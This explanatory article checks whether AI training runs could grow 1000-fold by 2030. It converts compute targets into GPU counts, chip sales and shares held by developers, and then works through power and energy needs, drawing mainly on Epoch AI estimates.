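# Checking whether AI training compute could grow 1000-fold: GPU counts, power draw and chip-factory capacity

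## What does a 1000-fold increase in training compute mean, and how is it checked?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers have increased it several-fold a year since about 2010, because models trained with more compute have tended to perform better, and many forecasts of AI progress assume that this growth will continue. A common version of this assumption is that the largest training runs of 2030 will use 1000 times as much compute as the largest of the mid-2020s. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, commissioned by Google DeepMind, makes this projection. More compute requires more chips, factories to make them and electricity to run them, so anyone can check the projection by comparing what it would require with what those industries could supply. The check is mostly division, but it also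 requires being clear about what the "1000 times" refers to.

### Operations, chips and H100-equivalents

Training consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers that have fractional parts, and each such step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Totals are written in shorthand, where 5e26 means 5 followed by 26 zeros. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) on each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by six gives about 3e23 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

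FLOP measures the amount of computation done, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip does it. The chips here are accelerators, which are built to perform huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Prominent examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the number of accelerators shipped by late 2025 at roughly 20 million.

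The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, from 2022. Its peak speed is about 1e15 FLOP/s when it stores each number in 16 bits and about 2e15 FLOP/s when it uses 8 bits, because less precise numbers are quicker to process. No training run sustains the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation, and estimates often assume 30 to 40%.

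Accelerators differ too much for a raw count to be meaningful, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and networking, which can matter a great deal in a real training run.

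### A thousand times which model?

Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2e25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 5e26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025. A 1000-fold increase therefore means 2e28 FLOP if measured from GPT-4 and 5e29 FLOP if measured from Grok 4. The targets differ by a factor of 25, which amounts to two years of growth if training compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a training run of 2e28 FLOP, which is only 40 times Grok 4, would arrive around late 2027 or early 2028.

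"Today's leading models" is a less precise baseline than a named model, because the most capable model may not have used the most training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got better returns from extra post-training (the stage after a model's initial pass through its data) on a smaller model than from another increase in size. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. A thousand times the compute of such a model would be under 6e28 FLOP, which is less than roughly an eighth of 1000 times Grok 4's compute.

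Epoch AI, the source of the projection, gives both a 1000-fold increase and a figure of 1e29 FLOP for the largest runs by 2030, but 1e29 FLOP is only 200 times Grok 4's training compute. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from Grok 4 would reach between 2.6e29 and 7e29 FLOP by the start of 2030, so 1e29 is probably best read as a round power of ten.

The definition of training compute is also partly unsettled. The usual convention counts the final training run but not the experiments that led up to it, which can use more compute than the run itself. There is no convention for synthetic data. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training material.

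We use the more demanding target as a worked example, with a baseline of 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025 and one training run of 5e29 FLOP by 2030. We call that training run the example run.

The baseline is an estimate. Epoch AI started from what was known about the resources behind Grok 3, made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up for Grok 4, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours (an H100-hour is one H100 working for one hour). Dividing 5e26 FLOP by that many hours implies about 5.6e14 FLOP/s from each chip, a little over half the 16-bit peak, which is high but possible. xAI's public statements are often vague, and Epoch AI warns of significant uncertainty. However, an error in the baseline has a limited effect on the date. If the baseline is wrong by a factor of two, the target shifts by the same factor, and at fivefold annual growth the date moves by about five months.

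Developers have probably completed larger runs since. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest *known* run, but leading companies now disclose very little. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) puts the largest pretraining run of 2026 at about 1.3e27 FLOP, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A comment under *My picture of the present in AI* reaches the same number for models of that generation, without inside information. Each leading company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity in late 2025. If 300 megawatts of that went to one training run, it could power about 200,000 H100s, which together peak at 4e20 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. Three months at 40% utilisation would then yield 1.3e27 FLOP. Every input to this calculation is a guess, so the result could easily be off by a factor of two.

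The example run is a 385-fold increase over 1.3e27 FLOP, and a 1000-fold increase from that baseline would be 1.3e30 FLOP. Changing the baseline barely changes the date of the example run, because a run 2.6 times the size of Grok 4 is what fivefold annual growth would produce about seven months after Grok 4, in early 2026. As long as the trend holds, a later baseline reduces both the multiple and the time remaining.

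### One run, one site, one company or the whole world?

A complete claim specifies an object, a threshold and a date. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), for example, specifies one model trained with at least 1e27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. If Nesov's estimate is right, a model has already reached that threshold. If a claim omits the object, "1000 times" can describe very different amounts of hardware.

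The example run would need far less than a thousand times the capacity of the largest data centre, because a large site can do far more than one run's worth of work. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the biggest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 every month. That is at least 4e26 FLOP a month, so the site could have matched Grok 4's total in under six weeks. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known AI data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by xAI's successor SpaceXAI, with a computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A thousand such sites would have 1.5 billion H100-equivalents, more than 90 times the world's working stock at the end of 2025.

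Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents across its whole fleet in December 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Roughly half of its compute in 2025 went to serving its products, and the other half went to research and development. In 2024 at least, most of the research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI could therefore grow its largest run much faster than its fleet for a while by giving that run a larger share of its compute.

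Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it was running. A single run's share could therefore grow up to 40-fold before it needed all of the world's AI chips.

### From growth rates to dates

In May 2024 Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For models that ranked among the ten largest at release, growth was faster at first, then slowed to 4.2 times a year after about 2018. For the largest language models, the rate since mid-2020 was 5.0 times a year, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Epoch AI recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary. Its more recent figure for frontier language models is 5 times a year since 2020, with an interval of 4 to 6.

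Converting a rate into a waiting time takes one formula. If compute multiplies by g each year, then

years = ln(1000) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln(1000) is about 6.91. The table applies it to rates measured for different objects, starting the clock in mid-2025.

| Growth per year | What has grown at this rate | Years to 1000x | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | Largest training runs, top of the interval | 3.9 | Spring 2029 |
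| 5x | Largest training runs, central estimate | 4.3 | Autumn 2029 |
| 4x | Largest training runs, bottom of the interval; OpenAI's fleet in 2024 and 2025 | 5.0 | Mid-2030 |
| 3x | World's stock of AI computing power in 2025 | 6.3 | Autumn 2031 |
| 2.5x | Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 7.5 | Start of 2033 |

The formula can also give the growth rate needed to reach a target, which here depends on what "by 2030" means. Reaching 1000 times Grok 4's training compute by the first day of 2030 requires growth of 4.6 times a year, near the top of the usual range of 4 to 5 times a year. Reaching it by the last day requires only 3.5 times a year, which is below that range.

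Training compute has grown this much before. GPT-3 took 3e23 FLOP to train in May 2020 and Grok 4 took about 5e26 some five years later, an increase of nearly 1700-fold, or 4.3 times a year. Epoch AI ran a similar test over a shorter period, extrapolating from GPT-3 to GPT-4's release date. Fourfold annual growth gave 1e25 FLOP and fivefold gave 3e25. The estimate for GPT-4 is between the two, at 2e25.

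Growth in training compute is less certain for the next five years than it was for the last five. Data on the biggest models is limited after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, and run length seems close to its limit because a run that goes on too long risks being overtaken by a rival that starts later with better chips and methods. If run lengths stop growing, compute growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

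### Stock and flow

The slower rates at the bottom of the table matter because training runs can't keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips forever. That supply can be measured as a stock, all the accelerators in existence, or as a flow, the number that factories make each year.

When chip production grows quickly, most of the world's computing power comes from new chips. If annual production, measured in computing power, multiplies by 2.5 each year, the latest year's output makes up 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of everything ever produced. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which means that two-thirds of it was less than a year old. If 2.5-fold growth continues, the chips that existed in mid-2025 will supply about 1% of the computing power available in mid-2030. Whether the example run is possible therefore depends on how much the factories make between now and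 then, and hardly at all on how many chips exist today. Dividing the computing power the run needs by a single year's production would overstate the share it takes up, since a developer can also train on chips from earlier years.

Buyers also need time to install the chips they receive, so perhaps 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then.

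A first rough test takes a training run that occupies 2.5% of world capacity and enlarges it 1000-fold over five years, keeping its length the same. If world capacity grows 2.3 times a year, the rate in Epoch AI's 2030 projection, it expands about 64-fold and the run takes up 39% of it. If capacity keeps tripling every year, as in 2025, it expands 243-fold and the run takes up about 10%, roughly a quarter of the share at the slower rate. Epoch AI assumed in a 2024 feasibility study that one company could obtain 10 to 40% of the existing supply. Both shares fall within that range, though the 39% only just does.

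Companies face the same limit. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15 to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI points out that if their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow faster than the world's total.

### The check in four steps

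Shares of world capacity are a crude guide, because they depend on assumed growth in that capacity. A fuller check estimates what is needed to build and run the machines.

1. Turn the target into chips. Divide the target in FLOP by the work that one accelerator does during the run, which is its peak FLOP/s × utilisation × the length of the run in seconds.
2. Turn the chips into power and wafers. Each chip draws electricity, and so do the networking and cooling around it. Each also uses up part of a logic wafer (the silicon disc on which a factory makes many computing dies at once), some high-bandwidth memory, and some capacity at the plants that package the two together.
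3. Compare each requirement with the supply that one developer could secure by the date. Rival developers, paying customers and other industries want the same chips, memory and electricity, so total supply is the wrong figure to use.
4. Find the tightest limit. Spare wafers are no help to a developer that can't get power, so the scarcest input sets the size of the largest possible run.

The steps also work in reverse, from a supply to the size of the training run it allows. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* starts with 10 gigawatts of electricity, enough for about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200-generation GPUs with a combined peak of 2e22 FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation for 100 days, these GPUs would complete a run of 5e28 FLOP, which is 100 times Grok 4's training compute and a tenth of the example run. To cover the remaining factor of ten, a developer would need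 some mix of more power, a longer run, higher utilisation and chips that do more work per watt.

What the answer means depends on the kind of limit used in step three. Some limits are physical. Training steps have to wait for one another, and signals take time to cross a cluster, so a run can use only so much compute in a given period, however many chips it has. Epoch AI estimated that ceiling at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP for 2024 hardware. The example run is a sixth of the lower figure. Reaching a target above a physical ceiling requires redesigning the machine, not just spending more money.

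Most of the limits in these checks are softer because they come from planned supply, meaning the factories, power plants and data centres that companies have announced, plus some allowance for growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on analyses of this sort when it describes continued growth as "technically feasible" until around 2030. These plans can change. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so in December 2026 companies still had time to add sites for 2030 that nobody had planned. If a target exceeds planned supply, the check shows that somebody would have to order more, and roughly by when.

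A forecast depends on what people will choose to do, so it can be well below what supply would permit. Epoch AI calls investment the largest uncertainty in its projection for this reason. Nesov expects slower growth, with a run of 2e28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2e29 in 2031. That is nearly fourfold growth a year up to 2028 and about 2.2-fold a year afterwards, which would make the largest run of 2031 less than half the size of the example run.

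## How many GPUs would it take?

The number of chips for a training run comes from one division:

chips = training compute / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × run length in seconds)

An H100 peaks at about 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation it performs 4e14 operations a second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip completes about 3.5e21 FLOP. The baseline of 5e26 FLOP therefore takes about 145,000 H100s, and the example run takes 145 million.

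The smaller number is realistic. According to Epoch AI, the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis had reached 200,000 H100-equivalents by February 2025, so xAI had enough chips for such a run months before it released Grok 4. The estimate of 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4 equals about 103,000 H100s running for 100 days. This count is lower because the estimate implies that each chip did more work.

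The larger number is seven times the number of H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. A developer can reduce it considerably by training at lower numerical precision, training for longer and using newer chips.

### Precision, utilisation and run length

Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones cuts the example run to 72 million chips. The compute target stays the same because training compute is usually counted without regard to precision. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which presents Epoch AI's database, states that an operation counts the same in any number format. This somewhat inflates the growth figures. If the baseline model trained in 16 bits and the example run used 8, part of the 1000-fold increase would consist of less precise operations.

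Developers already get much of this saving. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that major labs now widely train with 8-bit numbers. However, an 8-bit number has at most 256 possible values, so small adjustments to a model's parameters can be rounded away. Developers therefore keep the most sensitive steps at higher precision, and those steps don't speed up. If those steps took a fifth of the time in a 16-bit run, halving the other four-fifths would leave 60% of the original time, and the example run would need 87 million H100s instead of 72 million.

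Nvidia's Blackwell chips, on sale since around the end of 2024, can also compute with 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI found that past number formats took three to four years to spread, so 4-bit training could be common by the end of 2028. If it worked for a run of this size, it might halve the number of GPUs again. The counts below don't include that reduction.

The number of chips a run needs is inversely proportional to utilisation, so a run at 30% needs a third more chips than one at 40%. Utilisation also tends to fall at lower precision, because lower precision shortens the arithmetic more than the waits for data and for other chips. The Grok 4 estimate of 5.6e14 FLOP/s per chip is just over half of the H100's 16-bit peak, but only 28% of its 8-bit peak. If xAI trained mostly in 8 bits, the 40% assumed for the example run is generous. Multiplying Grok 4's chip-hours by 1000 avoids a separate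 guess about precision or utilisation, and gives 246 billion H100-hours.

Doubling the run to 200 days halves the count once more, to 36 million. The developer then needs those chips earlier. To finish by the last day of 2030, a 100-day run can start in late September, but a 200-day run has to start in mid-June, when the developer has fewer chips. If its fleet multiplies by g each year, a run of L years with a fixed finish date can complete work proportional to

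L × g^(−L)

assuming that it uses only the chips available at the start. This is largest when L = 1/ln(g). For a fleet that quadruples every year, the best length is 0.72 years, or about 263 days. Going from 100 to 200 days increases the work done by 37%, well short of double, because the fleet is about a third smaller at the earlier start.

Better training methods are another reason to start later. If they tripled the value of each operation every year, g would effectively be 12 and the best run length would be 147 days. A developer that adds chips during the run can train for longer. Two hundred days therefore looks like a reasonable upper assumption, and a much longer run would save little.

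| Assumptions | H100s for the baseline | H100s for the example run |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 100 days | 145,000 | 145 million |
| 8-bit, 40% utilisation, 100 days | 72,000 | 72 million |
| 8-bit, 40% utilisation, 200 days | 36,000 | 36 million |
| 8-bit, 30% utilisation, 200 days | 48,000 | 48 million |
| Grok 4's estimated chip-hours, spread over 200 days | 51,000 | 51 million |

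### Converting to current chips

The example run would use newer chips than the H100, which dates from 2022. Dividing the H100 count by a newer chip's speed relative to the H100 gives the number of newer chips needed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses an 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 and 1,299 trillion for Amazon's Trainium2, and rates the GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems at 2.53 H100-equivalents. The Huawei figure below is the midpoint of a range, because Huawei hasn't published an 8-bit specification.

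| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips for the example run (8-bit, 40%, 200 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 55 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 0.78 | 46 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 36 million |
| Google TPUv7 | about 2.3 | 16 million |
| Nvidia GB200 (per GPU) | 2.53 | 14 million |

Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks of 72 GPUs, so 14 million GPUs would fill about 200,000 racks. Chips sold in 2029 will be faster, so fewer would be needed. The count in H100-equivalents stays at 36 million whichever chip is used, so it is the better number to compare with supply.

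These conversions can easily be off by a factor of two. One cause is sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip half of its multiplications when the numbers contain zeros in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training doesn't produce that pattern, but Nvidia's specification sheets often give the peak with sparsity, which is double the usable "dense" peak. The H100's sparse 16-bit peak and dense 8-bit peak are both 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, so that figure alone could mean either one. Using the sparse 8-bit peak in the formula would give 18 million H100s for the example run, half the right answer.

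Mixing precisions causes similar errors. Dividing a Blackwell GPU's 4-bit peak speed by an H100's 8-bit peak makes the Blackwell look about five times as fast, but the ratio at the same precision is about 2.5. Comparing both chips at 8 bits or both at 16 usually gives nearly the same ratio, according to Epoch AI, because peak speed tends to double each time the number of bits halves.

The number also depends on what counts as a GPU. A Blackwell GPU contains two large dies (pieces of silicon) in one package, so a rack of 72 GPUs has 144 dies. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) describes its method as counting "by GPU dies" but gives 72 GPUs per rack, which is the number of packages. Nvidia has used both conventions. It first announced the rack for its next generation, Rubin, as the NVL144 and later renamed it the NVL72. Anyone who multiplies the number of dies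 by the speed of a whole package will get twice the rack's actual computing power.

### How many chips exist?

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total AI chip sales to date at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI later estimated that the total was about 16 million by the end of September 2025 and 20 million by the end of December, which implies sales of roughly 4 million in the fourth quarter of 2025.

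Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, during the first rush after ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

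At 2.5-fold annual growth, each quarter's sales are about 26% larger than the last. From 4 million in the final quarter of 2025, sales rise to 5.0, 6.3, 7.9 and 10.0 million in the four quarters of 2026. These add up to 29 million and bring the total to 49 million by the end of the year.

Two other figures give a rough check on this sum. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts a year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold, which would turn the 16 million of September 2025 into about 42 million a year later, compared with 39 million in the sum. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest AI data centres have a capacity of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies 44 million in July 2026, well above the 31 million in the sum. However, the 12 million includes sites still under construction,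 so the two numbers may not be comparable.

The sales figures are estimates, because chip makers rarely publish how many units they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) divides Nvidia's and AMD's revenue by average prices, and works out Google's purchases from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies its TPUs. For Amazon, it scales up from two large data centres to estimate 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Amazon has since disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026. If the disclosure covers the same chips, the central estimate was 1.1 million too high, which is a large error for Amazon but under 4% of the world total in H100-equivalents. Nvidia accounts for over 13 million of the 20 million total, and its figures are the most reliable. Most of the uncertainty ranges extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. At 2.5-fold annual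 growth, an error of that size in the total would shift any projected date by about five months.

### Projecting the stock to 2030

If installation takes a quarter or two, chips sold by the end of 2029 should be running by mid-June 2030, early enough to finish a 200-day run that year. The table adds projected sales for 2027, 2028 and 2029 to the 49 million.

| Growth in yearly sales after 2026 | Sum, in millions of H100-equivalents | Share for a run of 36 million | Share for a run of 51 million |
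|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (rate since 2024) | 49 + 73 + 181 + 453 = 756 | 5% | 7% |
| 2x | 49 + 58 + 116 + 232 = 455 | 8% | 11% |
| 1.3x (spending stops growing) | 49 + 38 + 49 + 64 = 200 | 18% | 26% |

The 1.3x row shows how fast sales, measured in computing power, would grow if chips improved but spending stayed the same. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically provided about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. The 2.5x row would also require much more spending. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and the largest cloud companies had been increasing theirs by about 70% a year. If total spending grew at that pace for three more years, it would reach about $5 trillion in 2029. For sales to keep growing 2.5-fold a year while chips improve by only 30%, spending would have to reach about $7 trillion that year, and factories would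 have to be able to make that many chips.

Faster growth is hard to justify. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the 49 million would become about 1.8 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, but the estimate includes the surge of 2023. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 alongside a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected 100 million by December 2027. The table's three rows give 122, 107 and 87 million for that date.

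These shares are mostly smaller than the 10 to 39% in the rough test, which scaled up a run occupying 2.5% of world capacity, mainly because the runs here are assumed to last longer. Perhaps 10 million H100-equivalents were running in mid-2025, and 2.5% of them could have supplied the chip-hours used to train Grok 4 in about six weeks. Spreading the same work over 200 days takes about a fifth as many chips.

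### How much of the stock could one run use?

No single developer ever has access to all the world's chips. The table compares the largest users, based on Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running then.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
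| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 6.1 million chips, or 38% of those running. If installation took two quarters instead of one, only about 12 million chips were running, and the five used about half of them.

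The OpenAI figure is fairly reliable because two methods gave similar results. Epoch AI converted the electrical capacity that OpenAI had disclosed into chips and got 1.74 million. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending gave 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure is less reliable because it comes mainly from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025.

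The company that owns an AI chip is often not the one using it. Five cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, but roughly half of its capacity went to its cloud business, and DeepMind shared the rest with products such as recommendation systems. Developers can also rent from their rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

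The share available to a single run is the product of three fractions: the developer's share of the world's chips, the fraction of its chips used for research and development, and the fraction of those used for the final run. *AI 2027* projected that each of the two or three largest companies would have 15 to 20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. If a developer has 20%, uses half for research and development, as OpenAI did in 2025, and gives half of that to one run, the run gets 5% of the world's chips.

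In the 2.5x row, 5% is 38 million H100-equivalents, just enough for a run that needs 36 million but not for one that needs 51 million. In the 2x row, 5% is 23 million, so the developer would have to give the run most of its research compute. If spending stops growing, 5% is only 10 million, and the developer would need about nine-tenths of its whole fleet for 200 days, leaving little for experiments or paying customers.

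Committing even a quarter of a fleet to one run appears to be well above current practice. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database was about 9.4e26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September. Training it in 100 days at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation would take 136,000 H100-equivalents, or 8% of OpenAI's December 2025 fleet. Even in the 2.5x row, a developer with a fifth of the world's chips would have to commit three times that share of its fleet, for twice as long, to complete the example run.

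Two trends affect how willing a developer would be to do that. Paying customers want the same chips, and Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that rental prices had risen by about 30% that year because supply was tight. But chips are improving faster at running AI agents than at raw arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. If customer demand grew more slowly than the capacity for running agents, serving customers would take a shrinking share of the chips and leave more for training.

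Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A developer that used only chips located in the United States would need about 28% of them to have 20% of the world's AI compute.

A single data centre might be able to hold the run. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growing from Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 to 36 million would take 4.6 doublings. A site would reach that size in mid-2029 if the trend continued and it could get enough electricity.

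### When the share has to stop rising

If the largest run keeps growing faster than the world's stock of chips, the time until its share of the stock reaches some ceiling is

years = ln(ceiling / share today) / ln(run growth / stock growth)

Training Grok 4 took enough chip-hours to occupy about 1% of the chips running in mid-2025 for 100 days. If the compute used in 100-day runs grows fivefold a year and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles annually, assuming each H100-equivalent keeps doing the same amount of work. It would reach 16% in mid-2029 and pass 100% in early 2032, which is impossible, so fivefold growth has to end before then.

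The practical limit comes much sooner. A developer that has 20% of the world's chips and uses half of them for one run can supply 10% of the world's stock, and on this path the run needs that much by autumn 2028. If the run grows fourfold a year instead, it reaches 10% in about May 2030. If it grows fivefold a year and the stock only doubles, it reaches 10% at the start of 2028. Lengthening the run from 100 to 200 days halves the share it needs, which delays the limit by one year on the first path, but a developer can do this only once.

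On that first path, the example run would take place in autumn 2029 and use about 20% of the world's running chips for 100 days, or 10% for 200 days, which is at the practical ceiling. Waiting until mid-2030 would lower the 200-day share to the 7% in the table, because so many of the chips would be new.

The known runs of 2026 haven't followed this path. Fivefold annual growth would have produced a run about 6.5 times the size of Grok 4's by September 2026, but GPT-6 Astra's is estimated at 1.9 times. Assuming a 100-day run, it probably used closer to 0.5% of the running stock than 2%. Larger runs may well exist, because about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest. But if GPT-6 Astra is close to the true maximum, developers have more unused capacity than the calculation suggests and also further to grow. They would need growth of about 4.3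 times a year from that run to reach 5e29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

Once a run reaches its ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the stock does. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the next tenfold increase takes 30 months, compared with 17 months at the fivefold rate. For runs to keep growing fivefold a year, the computing power that chip makers sell would also have to grow fivefold a year.

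## How much power would they draw, and can it be supplied in time?

A training run needs enough power to run all its chips and the equipment around them at once. This is about 1.7 kW per H100, so the 145 million H100s in the simplest version of the example run would need 246 GW, more than half of the 477 GW that US power plants produced on average in 2023. Lower precision, a longer run and more efficient chips cut the requirement to about 15 GW, which is still more than ten times the power that the largest AI data centre had in November 2026.

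### What a data centre must provide for each chip

An H100's rated power is 700 W. Other equipment more than doubles this.

| Level | Watts per H100 | What this level adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 700 | |
| Server with eight chips | 1,275 | Ordinary processors, fans and networking inside the server |
| Whole cluster | about 1,420 | Storage and the switches that link servers |
| Facility | about 1,700 | Cooling and losses in power conversion |

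A common server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote under contract to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit energy research organisation. For the cluster, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the chip's power rating by 2.03, which gives 1,421 W per chip.

The first three rows of the table show IT power, the power that computing equipment draws, and the last row shows facility power. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE) and can't fall below 1. Pilz and colleagues use an average of 1.10 for AI data centres in 2025. Epoch AI uses a *peak* ratio in its site estimates, about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, because a site must be able to cool itself on the hottest day. Multiplying 1,421 W by 1.2 gives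 1,705 W, almost exactly the 1,700 W in Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility study.

Real sites are close to these figures. xAI's Colossus 1 had about 150 MW for its first 100,000 H100s, or 1.5 kW each. At 1.7 kW per GPU, the chip draws 41% of the total, which is close to the share of about 40% that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports for GPUs in AI data centres.

Announcements often don't specify whether a site's stated power is IT power or facility power. A site with 1 GW of IT power needs 1.2 to 1.4 GW of supply, while a site with 1 GW of facility power has 0.7 to 0.8 GW for computing.

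### Power and energy for the example run

Each row of this table changes one assumption from the row above.

| Assumptions (1.7 kW per H100) | H100-equivalents | Facility power | Energy at full draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 100 days | 145 million | 246 GW | 590 TWh |
| 8-bit | 72 million | 123 GW | 295 TWh |
| 200 days | 36 million | 61 GW | 295 TWh |
| Chips four times as efficient as the H100 | 36 million | 15 GW | 74 TWh |
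| Grok 4's estimated chip-hours, multiplied by 1000 | 51 million | 22 GW | 105 TWh |

A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity use, and a gigawatt-hour is the amount used by drawing 1 GW for one hour. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is 1,000 gigawatt-hours. Doubling the length of the training run halves the power needed but leaves the total energy unchanged, because half as many chips work for twice as long. Lower precision and better chips reduce both power and energy.

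The energy is easier to supply than the power. The example run would use 74 TWh, which is less than 2% of the roughly 4,250 TWh the United States generates in a year, but 15% of the 485 TWh that the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates data centres used worldwide in 2025. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* gives that estimate and a higher one of 788 TWh from the Energy Institute, whose figure includes cryptocurrency mining.

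Consumption would probably be lower than 74 TWh. Epoch AI puts the average draw of large AI data centres at 60 to 80% of capacity, which would reduce the total to 44 to 59 TWh. The sites would still need 15 GW of capacity for when everything runs at once.

### Can chips become four times as efficient?

The fourfold gain comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study. Operations per watt in GPUs used for machine learning had improved 1.28-fold a year since 2010, and at that rate they would improve about fourfold by the end of the decade.

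Other measurements show efficiency improving at similar or faster rates. EPRI cites one estimate of 26% a year, from 47 GPUs used between 2010 and 2023, and another of 40% a year, from nine widely used AI chips since 2019. The first is statistically firmer, but the second may better describe the chips that leading developers buy. Nvidia's B200 is 62% more efficient than the H100, or 27% a year over the two years between them. Pilz and colleagues found that the efficiency of whole AI supercomputers, including their cooling, improved by 34% a year.

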